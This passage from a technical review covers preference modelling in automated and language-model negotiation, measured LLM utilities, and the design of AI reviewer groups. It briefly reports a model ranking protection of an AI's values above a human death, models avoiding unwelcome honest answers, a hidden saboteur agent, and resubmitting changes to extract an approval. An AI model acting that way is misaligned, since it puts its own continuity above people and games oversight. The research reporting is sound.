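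Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether random proposals are a good baseline. It included "risk-seeking" members, who made no predictions and always proposed the combination they liked best. Against every hotel except Agent K, teams of these members did at least as well as Bayesian teams at all three levels of similarity. For example, dissimilar risk-seeking teams facing Boulware reached a joint utility of 0.294, compared with 0.271 for Bayesian teams. But against Agent K, they reached 0.060, compared with 0.209. The evidence for learning therefore comes mainly from negotiations with opponents that may walk away without a deal.

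### Asking for more

Reservation utilities often mattered more than learning. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues compared Bayesian teams whose reservation utilities were 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. The next table shows how raising the reservation utility from 0.50 to 0.65 affected results against Agent K.

| Team | Combinations struck out | Negotiations ending in a deal | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 23.8% → 73.7% | 100% → nearly 100% | 0.263 → 0.350 |
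| Average | 34.2% → 81.8% | 100% → 74.2% | 0.248 → 0.242 |
| Dissimilar | 72.6% → 90.8% | 86.6% → 18.3% | 0.209 → 0.068 |

Similar teams could ask for more because their members still had many combinations in common. Dissimilar teams had fewer than one combination in ten left, too few for good predictions to help much. In most negotiations, they and Agent K found none of these that both would accept.

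The other three hotels eventually conceded, so every negotiation with them still ended in a deal, and teams benefited from the higher reservation utility. It raised the joint utility of dissimilar teams facing the Boulware hotel from 0.271 to 0.409, whereas learning had raised it by only 0.017.

For a real traveller, however, the reservation utility is the lowest utility she would accept, not a setting to adjust. If Ana would accept 0.5, an agent that holds out for 0.65 on her behalf overstates her minimum.

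### Where the classifier goes wrong

The classifier treats the issues as independent. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the weighted sum already does the same. But a combination is acceptable only if its total passes a threshold, so a good meal can make up for a poor room, which the classifier doesn't capture because it judges each option separately.

Carmen and David's smaller booking shows the problem. Suppose each of their five open combinations has won one Borda count, and the four forbidden ones are the unacceptable examples. The apartment appears in one of the five acceptable examples and two of the four unacceptable ones. Breakfast alone appears in two acceptable examples and one unacceptable one, as does breakfast with dinner. With a prior of 0.5, the apartment gets a probability of 0.39 with either meal plan, even though Carmen has ruled it out with breakfast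 alone and would accept it with both meals at a low enough price. The forbidden combination lowers the open one's score, although nobody can propose it.

Twin rooms never appear among the four unacceptable examples, so every combination that includes them gets a probability of 1, even twin rooms without meals, which Carmen would refuse at most prices. Similarly, a combination gets a probability of 0 if any of its options has never appeared in an acceptable example. If a combination contains one option missing from the acceptable examples and another missing from the unacceptable ones, the formula divides zero by zero.

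The standard remedy is to start every count at one instead of zero. Two of the 2014 researchers later used it in another learning method, described in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunali, Aydogan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017). In Carmen and David's case, it would lower the probability for twin rooms without meals from 1 to 0.67.

The examples can also mislead. In an average team with reservation utilities of 0.5, the forbidden list supplies about 1,400 unacceptable examples before bargaining starts. If each rejected hotel offer adds one more, the later rejections barely change the shares. A rejection may also count against the wrong issue. For example, if the team turns down twin rooms with breakfast and dinner at $390 a night, the classifier counts this against the rooms and the meals, although the members may have objected only to the price.

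A combination can win the Borda count because three members love it, even if the fourth would accept it only at the lowest possible price. The team classifier can't represent that member's reluctance because it models the team as a whole.

Mislabelled examples would be more dangerous in a group of AI reviewers. If an agent learned from past database changes that three models had approved, it would treat every false approval as an example of an acceptable change and be more likely to propose similar changes.

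Members' demands also fall over time, as David's did between rounds 8 and 9. But a combination the team rejects early on remains an example of an unacceptable offer until the end. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues chose a probabilistic method partly because the hotel may later accept what it once refused, yet their counts give an old rejection as much weight as a new one.

The published gains may be somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 70% exploration period and the 30% escape probability by trying different values on some of their test scenarios, so these settings may suit those scenarios unusually well. They also tested only three or four teams at each level of similarity, all bargaining over the same hotel. Repeating each pairing 20 times reduces the effect of chance within that pairing, but it can't show how well the method would work for other teams or in other domains.

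### Estimating a whole utility function

A member could instead estimate the other side's entire utility function and use it to predict what they would accept. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) presents such a method for negotiations between two agents.

Each hypothesis in their method is a complete guess at the opponent's preferences. It ranks the issues by importance and turns the ranks into weights, so three issues get weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. It also specifies whether the score for each issue rises steadily along the range of options, falls steadily, or peaks somewhere in between. The agent can approximate more complicated preferences by mixing several hypotheses according to their probabilities.

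The agent sees the opponent's offers but not how much the opponent values them. Hindriks and Tykhonov fill the gap by assuming that the opponent starts with its best offer and concedes steadily, so that its offer at step t should be worth about u′ = 1 − 0.05t to it. A hypothesis gains probability if it gives the offer a similar utility:

P(b | h) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(u(b | h) − u′)² / (2σ²))

Here b is the offer, h is the hypothesis, and u(b | h) is what the offer would be worth to the opponent if h were true. The spread σ represents how unsure the agent is about how fast the opponent concedes.

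Suppose Ana's agent is unsure whether the hotel cares most about price or about the cancellation fee, and assigns the two equal probability. It expects the hotel's offer at t = 2 to be worth about 0.9 to the hotel. The actual offer would be worth 0.88 if price matters most and 0.60 if the fee does. With a σ of 0.1, the probability that price matters most rises to 0.99, but with a σ of 0.3 it rises only to 0.62. An agent that sets σ too low is too confident about how its opponent concedes, and can quickly become certain of the wrong preferences.

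With n issues and m possible shapes for each, there are n! × mⁿ hypotheses, or about 394 million for seven issues and five shapes. Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version estimates the weight and shape of each issue separately, using its current best estimates for everything else. For seven issues with five candidate weights and five candidate shapes each, it updates only 70 hypotheses.

In one test with four issues and 810,000 possible outcomes, a dealer using the full method reached deals worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the buyer. A rival strategy with domain knowledge reached 0.78 and 0.77, and one that simply conceded reached 0.64 and 0.56. On a problem with ten issues and over seven million outcomes, the faster version performed about as well as the rival with domain knowledge. These tests measured deal quality, and Hindriks and Tykhonov left the accuracy of the learned preferences to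 future work.

Their method handles falling demands better than the 2014 classifier because it compares each offer with what the opponent should be asking for at that moment. But it would be hard to use on teammates, because a member would need to follow each teammate's proposals over time, and the 2014 protocol keeps proposals anonymous. The three shapes also need options that lie along a scale, as prices and dates do, whereas options such as a gym, wi-fi and a guided tour have no obvious order.

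### Simpler counts

Many negotiating agents use frequency models, which estimate an opponent's preferences by counting how often it asks for each option. Tunali and colleagues describe the best-known version, used by an agent called HardHeaded. Suppose an opponent negotiating over laptops has asked for a Dell 20 times, a Mac 15 times and an HP 10 times. The model divides each count by the largest, so Dell scores 1, Mac 0.75 and HP 0.5. The model also estimates how much each issue matters to the opponent. It gives all issues equal weight at first, then raises an issue's weight whenever the opponent leaves it unchanged from one offer to the next.

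The 2014 classifier also relies on counts, but it compares acceptable examples with unacceptable ones. HardHeaded's model uses only the opponent's own offers, so it doesn't need to infer the reason for a rejection.

But the model makes other mistakes. If an opponent repeats one offer for a long time, no issue changes, so all the estimated weights drift towards equality. If an opponent concedes on an important issue late in the negotiation and makes up for it on several minor ones, the model raises the wrong weights.

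Tunali and colleagues reduce these errors by comparing blocks of offers instead of consecutive pairs. If the opponent seems to have conceded on some issue between two blocks, the model raises the weights of the issues whose pattern of options stayed the same. These increases shrink as the deadline approaches. The model also dampens the effect of how often the opponent requested each option, so an HP requested half as often as a Dell scores 0.85 instead of 0.5, and a brand the opponent never requested still scores 0.47.

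The researchers ran 3,200 negotiations with assigned preferences in eight domains. They measured how well estimated utilities correlated with true utilities across the possible offers, where 1 is a perfect match. Against Agent K, the new model scored 0.91 and HardHeaded's model scored 0.83. Against an opponent that conceded early, they scored 0.84 and 0.68.

Tunali and colleagues write that frequency models tend to outperform Bayesian ones in practice, partly because they make weaker assumptions about the opponent and partly because they are faster, which gives the agent time to explore more offers. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita (2023) removed the speed advantage by giving every model the same number of offers. Averaged over the whole negotiation, HardHeaded's frequency model was then more accurate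 than the faster 2008 Bayesian model against only four of nine opponent strategies.

Chang and Fujita also tested a new Bayesian model that assumes only that the opponent tends to concede, at no particular rate. A hypothesis about the opponent's preferences loses probability when it implies that the opponent's latest offer is better for the opponent than the one before. Against an opponent that conceded very quickly at the start, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the true preferences. The 2008 model had −0.30 and HardHeaded's model had −0.48, both worse than guessing. The new model's correlation was at least 0.63 against all nine strategies, so the 2008 model's poor results probably came more from its assumption of a fixed rate of concession than from Bayes' rule.

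Frequency counts remain in use even so. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a recent negotiating agent that updates its counts with every offer it receives.

All these methods need many offers to learn from. Chang and Fujita's models had 5,000 per negotiation. Software agents can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, while people may exchange only ten (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*). People compensate by talking about what they want. Agents built on language models can do the same, and Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) combine Bayesian tracking of preferences with language models in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*.

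## Adding preference models to language-model negotiators

In April 2026, Konishi and colleagues published the closest test so far of whether Bayesian models of teammates' preferences help language models agree. Six agents, all running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, negotiate over building a sports park in a harbour. Each agent makes only about four offers in 24 rounds, but every offer comes with a written statement.

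### Six parties, three acceptable deals

The parties are SportCo, which wants to build the park; a tourism department that would help pay for it; an environmental league; a labour union; the neighbouring cities; and the mayor. They must agree on the type of infrastructure, the protection of the local ecology, hiring rules, federal funding and compensation for the neighbouring cities. The options allow 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 720 possible deals. Konishi and colleagues gave each party a reservation utility in points and a private score for every option, with totals of up to 100 points.

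Only three deals reach all six reservation utilities. All three combine amphibious infrastructure, a balanced approach to ecology and $300 million in compensation, but they differ in hiring rules and funding. The next table shows how many points each is worth.

| Party | Reservation utility | Union priority, $2 billion | 2:1 hiring ratio, $2 billion | 1:1 hiring ratio, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
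| SportCo | 53 | 54 | 59 | 55 |
| Tourism department | 70 | 72 | 74 | 90 |
| Environmental league | 45 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Labour union | 50 | 88 | 81 | 61 |
| Neighbouring cities | 50 | 54 | 50 | 53 |
| Mayor | 55 | 74 | 68 | 55 |

SportCo makes the final proposal. The group reaches full agreement if that deal satisfies all six parties, and five-party agreement if it satisfies at least five, including SportCo and the tourism department. Another 18 deals meet only the lower standard. (The paper's formula requires a score above the reservation utility, but the count of three is correct only if an equal score is enough.)

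The 2014 protocol could solve this game without learning. None of the five issues is predictable, so each party's forbidden set would contain every deal below its reservation utility. If all six parties reported their sets honestly, merging them would leave only the three deals in the table. Preference models are for groups whose members can't or won't give a mediator their forbidden sets, as in the sports-park game, where the parties keep their scores private and there is no mediator.

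### Learning from offers and statements

An agent that models preferences keeps a set of hypotheses about every other party's preferences, as in Hindriks and Tykhonov's method. Each hypothesis combines one of 120 possible rankings of the five issues with one of 720 combinations of preference shapes, giving 86,400 hypotheses per party. A hypothesis becomes more probable when, if it were true, the party's offer would be worth about as much to that party as it is expected to demand at that point.

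Konishi and colleagues set the spread σ, which controls how strongly a mismatch counts against a hypothesis, to 1.0, but they don't give the utility scale. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a hypothesis that is wrong by 0.3 loses only about 4% of its weight per offer, so the agent learns almost nothing from offers. This setting is worth testing first when rebuilding the method.

To learn from statements, a language model turns each one into a target and a stance. The target is an issue, an option, or a comparison between two issues or two options, and the stance is "prefer" or "oppose". The method then applies Luce's choice axiom, which assumes that people pick things in proportion to their value. Under hypothesis h, the probability that a party expresses a preference for issue x is

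P(z | h) = w_x / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

Here z is the parsed statement and the w's are the weights that h gives to the five issues. The combined update multiplies the evidence from the offer d and the statement:

P(h | d, z) ∝ P(d | h) × P(z | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The agent divides the results by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose SportCo's agent thinks hiring rules are equally likely to have the union's highest weight, 5/15, or its lowest, 1/15. The union then says that hiring rules matter to it, a statement five times as likely if they have the highest weight. If the union's offer is only two-thirds as likely under that hypothesis as under the other, the combined odds are 10 to 3, so the probability that hiring has the highest weight rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

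The update treats the offer and the statement as independent evidence given the party's preferences. But a party's statement usually explains its offer, so the agent partly counts the same evidence twice. It also overcounts repeated statements. If the union made the same remark four times, the odds from its statements alone would be 625 to 1.

That makes exaggeration powerful, but Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful. They suggest later adding a reliability score for each party. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a series of five-party negotiations where one party secretly wanted every deal to fail. After each negotiation, a language model counted each party's cooperative and uncooperative acts, and a Bayesian rule outside the model turned the counts into a trust score. The agents identified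 the saboteur within a few negotiations. Trust scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the instructions explained how to use them.

### What the preference models added

Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method. In some, only SportCo modelled the other parties' preferences, and in others all six agents did. They also tested a version in which GPT-4.1 guessed the other parties' scores without Bayes' rule.

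| Preference model | Agents using it | Full agreement | Five-party agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian, offers only | SportCo | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian, offers only | All six | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Bayesian, offers and statements | SportCo | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Bayesian, offers and statements | All six | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Scores guessed by GPT-4.1 | SportCo | 0.40 | 0.75 |
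| Scores guessed by GPT-4.1 | All six | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement came from having every agent track offers, which raised full agreement from 0.37 to 0.56. Tracking statements as well raised it to 0.62. With 500 runs per method, this second increase is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the first. Five-party agreement was slightly higher with offers alone (0.92 against 0.89), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

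When groups failed, someone had usually already proposed a workable deal. Even without preference models, somebody proposed a deal acceptable to five parties in 97% of the runs, but SportCo's final proposal was acceptable to five in only 76%.

The accuracy of the estimates doesn't fully explain the results. SportCo's estimates of the other parties' scores had a typical error of 12.6 points per option when the model used offers and statements, 13.7 when it used offers alone, and 12.8 when GPT-4.1 guessed the scores. GPT-4.1's guesses were more accurate than the offer-only estimates but led to far fewer agreements. Perhaps the guesses changed too much from round to round, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

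The Bayesian models' estimates were particularly poor for the environmental league, which cares only about infrastructure and ecology. With the method Hindriks and Tykhonov proposed for turning ranks into weights, every hypothesis gives the other three issues at least 40% of the total weight, so no amount of evidence can lead to the right answer. The typical error for the league was 18 points with offers alone, 14 with statements added, and 11 when GPT-4.1 guessed.

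A program determined these agreements by comparing SportCo's final proposal with the assigned scores and counting who would be satisfied. The agents didn't vote, and real votes could have turned out differently. Agents did vote in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations. There, GPT-5.4-Mini without step-by-step reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which somebody accepted less than their own minimum, was 67.8%. With reasoning, the rate was 14.7%, and two other reasoning models made no invalid agreements.

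The scoring program may also have been too generous. Konishi and colleagues extended the code of an earlier benchmark, which Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, examined closely. The original script lowers the final proposer's reservation utility by 10 points and, if the final proposal is unreadable, substitutes that party's last readable one. Konishi and colleagues don't say whether they changed either rule. If they kept the 10-point reduction, 12 deals would count as full agreement instead of 3. All the agreement rates would then be inflated, though the comparison between methods would still be informative.

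### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent can have a counterpart's priorities and still make poor use of them. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had a buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, bargain over ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, model, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice on how to exploit it. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Utility was scaled so that 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

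| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the seller clearly didn't gain. Halfway through the negotiation, about 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their reasoning were correct, so the agents had understood the lists. A repeat of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern.

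Sellers gave buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. When the two sides preferred different options on features such as the car's model or interior, buyers got the option they wanted in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended mostly on the first price anyone mentioned. Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and ask for. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and didn't make the deals more efficient.

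This would be a failure for a car dealer, but a team that needs everyone's approval may benefit from members who give the others what they want. When both sides were informed, their combined utility rose from 1.096 to 1.148, but deals did not become more frequent. Better knowledge of preferences therefore doesn't always produce more agreement, although it did in the sports-park game.

Newer models have a related weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in price negotiations against a simulated opponent with a hidden price limit, urgency and attitude. In one condition, they used Bayes' rule to calculate exact probabilities about the opponent and gave these to the agent in every round. This closed only 1% of the gap between Opus 4.7's usual results and those of a program designed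 to bargain optimally. For Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, it closed 18%.

When the researchers told Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 the opponent's true limit, urgency and attitude, the models closed the rest of the gap. Part of that improvement came from information that no preference model could have supplied. Still, adding a table of probabilities to an agent's instructions will probably not help much.

Telling the proposer which deals the others are likely to accept may help more. Ali's proposers did better once they could see how many groups each plan would benefit, but they still offered a plan that benefited all three groups in only about half of the games. Choosing at random would have done about as well, because two of the four plans in each game benefited all three groups. Code that removed the plans that didn't would have done better than the model did with the counts.

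### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Researchers have also tried to improve the model's own reasoning about preferences. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to simulated users. For each of four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price), a user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or has no preference. This allows 624 users, excluding one with no preferences at all. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The researchers tested its predictions on new sets of flights.

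The comparison was an ordinary program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, and after each choice it rules out everyone who would have picked a different flight. It then recommends the flight that best fits the average preferences of those who remain. After five rounds, it was right 81% of the time.

The language models learned much less. After five rounds, Gemma 2, a small model from Google, was right 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and it did no better after thirty. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Even when the researchers told Gemma what the user wanted, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

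Qiu and colleagues then further trained three small models on 6,240 conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, the models learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The next table shows how often each model was right after five rounds. The second row shows a different approach, in which a model without this further training rates the user's preferences and a program uses the ratings to choose a flight.

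| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model chooses | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Untrained model rates preferences, program chooses | 48% | 47% | 34% |
| Model trained on correct answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
| Model trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 75% | 68% |

Training a model to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, including its mistakes, works better than training it on the correct answers. The Assistant's guess is the best one available given what the user has chosen so far. In the first round, nobody could deduce the correct answer from the evidence, so a model trained on the correct answers learns to make choices that the evidence doesn't support.

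The training also carried over to other tasks. Without seeing any hotel examples, Bayes-trained Gemma recommended the right hotel 66% of the time, up from 37%. On a shopping task with real products, it improved from 54% to 73%. The shopping result is more useful to designers, because a Bayesian program would be hard to write for products described in free text.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined what the trained models had learned, mainly in Gemma. The Bayes-trained version matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When the Bayes-trained version disagreed, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice.

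The researchers then used probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. They found estimates of the user's preferences in the middle layers of both trained versions, and the Bayes-trained version's estimates were closer to the assistant's. To test whether the models used these estimates, they replaced them with different ones and checked whether the recommendations changed when they should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77 on this test, and the other version scored 0.52, which is close to chance.

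They also fed each version's internal estimates into the assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the assistant by 2 percentage points for the Bayes-trained version and 9 for the other. So the Bayes-trained model already uses its estimates about as well as the formula would, and most of its remaining errors come from the estimates themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't call it a genuine Bayesian decision maker, partly because replacing its estimates didn't always change its recommendations as it should have.

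### Where to keep the estimates

A designer can keep estimates of members' preferences in a separate program, prompt the language model for estimates, or train the model to form its own.

For a group that needs unanimity, the evidence best supports using a separate program that estimates preferences. It produced the highest rate of full agreement in the sports-park game, and people can inspect its estimates at any time. But it needs a list of issues and options, and a set of hypotheses that includes preferences like the environmental league's. It should also estimate reservation utilities, which Konishi and colleagues leave to future work. Without them, their program can estimate which deals the union prefers, but not which it would accept.

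Asking the model takes the least work, and the model can consider preferences that nobody listed in advance. But this method gave the worst results in both the sports-park game and the flight task. Those results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is worth repeating with a current one. A designer who uses this method should probably let a program make the final calculation. In the flight task, that helped four of the five untrained models for which Qiu and colleagues report results, including GPT-4.1 Mini, which improved from 42% to 50%.

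Training makes the most sense when nobody can write the preferences down as a formula, as in the shopping task. Training took about an hour per model on four high-end processors. The designer needs access to the model's weights and a Bayesian program for at least one similar task. Qiu and colleagues trained only small models that served one user at a time, so their results don't show whether a trained model could keep track of five teammates. The model's estimates of users' preferences are also hidden inside the network, where only tools such as probes can find them.

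Training may also help when people's choices are inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their preferences and then choose flights. The Bayes-trained models predicted these choices better than the Bayesian Assistant, probably because the assistant permanently rules out any preferences that conflict with even one choice. A program that only lowered the probability of those preferences would handle inconsistent choices better.

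In all the other tests, the experimenters assigned the preferences, so they could calculate who was satisfied and how far off each estimate was. For the 500 participants, they had only the ratings, and some people chose flights that contradicted their own ratings. The Bayesian Assistant and the trained models were less accurate for the participants than for the simulated users. The untrained models did well from the first round, probably because many people want predictable things such as cheaper flights, but they didn't improve as they saw more choices.

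## Working with preferences that are learned rather than given

When people in the flight study chose flights that contradicted their own ratings, the data didn't show whether the choices or the ratings were closer to what they wanted. Designers face the same problem with every AI member of a team. The 2014 guarantee assumes that members know their own utilities, but a language model has no table of weights and scores, so designers have to use a measured or trained substitute.

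### Four stand-ins for a utility function

One option is to work backwards from the model's choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are 0.5 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time.

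Designers can also ask a model to state its preferences, but the answer may not match its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient was ill, and separately asked them to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers used both answers to infer how the models weighed different errors. For example, a model that diagnoses an illness it rates only 20% likely treats a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. All the models, including GPT-5, struggled to describe the weights that best explained their decisions and to adopt weights that the researchers gave them. An instruction to treat lost data as ten times worse than a delay may therefore not make an AI reviewer vote that way.

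A reward model provides a number for every output, but the number has no natural zero. Developers commonly train these models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer output i to output j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result of this formula. Comparisons between outputs can therefore show which is better, but not whether either is acceptable, so they don't give a reservation utility. Designers can fix this by including inaction among the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) includes "no change" among its outcomes and sets that outcome's utility to 0.

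If the member represents a user, its utility function should be an estimate of what that user wants. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) estimated preferences from the way people asked for flights. Someone who chooses an expensive JetBlue flight might like JetBlue or like expensive flights. If they call it "the JetBlue flight", they probably care about the airline. The researchers' program used Bayes' rule to combine evidence from the flight and the wording, and was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than programs that used the wording only to identify the flight.

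### How steady the preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that a single set of utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples formed a preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

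These outcomes were hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would find unwelcome. A veto is often unwelcome too, so anyone building a group of AI reviewers should test whether they avoid casting one.

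Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell questioned Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to take a side, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale offered that option. Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates such preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny a bias when asked outright, and they put more trust in the pattern of its choices. Whichever side is right, designers should measure preferences in the format that the group will use to vote, because a member that must answer yes or no may act differently from one that can abstain.

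Preference cycles can also follow a pattern even when they are rare. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between pairs of options. In moral dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain such results, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The number of rankings needed varied by subject as well as by model. One was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, but its judgments of jokes required about three.

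A member like this can vote differently each time it sees the same proposal. Suppose a reviewer uses a lenient ranking for 70% of its votes and a strict one for the rest, and would approve a particular change only under the lenient one. If the ranking is drawn independently for each vote, an agent that submits the change three times has a 97% chance of getting at least one approval. Refusals should therefore be final unless the proposal changes in substance.

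Context affects models' choices more than wording does. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, and paraphrasing did in 10%. Across 50 outcomes, rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so broad priorities were stable. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the models' trade-offs varied much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values or design above preventing one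 death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

Estimates of a user's preferences have similar problems. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a person wanted. They asked the models for the most that person would pay for each of several items, and then how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If someone would pay $300 for one room and $350 for another, and both have the same listed price, the price change should be $50. The researchers averaged 15 answers to each question and looked for the set of values that best fitted those averages. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending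 on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons.

A language model's choice sometimes reflects only the order of the options. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), Grok 3 chose among four meaningless labels whose order varied, and it picked the first one listed in all 50 trials. A mediator that collects rankings from language models should shuffle the proposals separately for each member, or the first one listed may win the Borda count because of its position.

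Preferences measured in one task also don't always carry over to others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94% of a model's other choices between outcomes. They then told models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Work for a high-ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 77% of the time. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found that standard preference tests did not consistently predict choices in games about shared resources, although models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. To predict votes, designers should therefore measure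 preferences in tasks that closely resemble the vote.

These studies suggest that current models are reliable on broad rankings, such as that a lost database is worse than a slow one. They are much less reliable on trade-offs, such as how much speed makes up for a small risk. The weighted sum in the 2014 method consists of such trade-offs.

### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

Even if a model always behaved consistently, its behaviour would not reveal what it wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), which many different pairs of p and R can produce.

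Suppose a reviewer approves every fast database change, including some that destroy data. The next table gives four explanations for this behaviour. The first three are versions of cases that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any behaviour.

| What the reviewer wants | How it decides |
|---|---|
| To approve exactly the changes it approves | It always picks the best option |
| To refuse exactly the changes it approves | It always picks the worst option |
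| Nothing | It follows a fixed habit |
| To protect data and save time | It often overlooks the danger to data |

All four explanations predict the same votes in every future case, so watching the reviewer for longer can't rule any of them out, even though most people would find the last one the most plausible. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first three are among the simplest available, because each adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. They also show that reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple, but with the opposite preferences.

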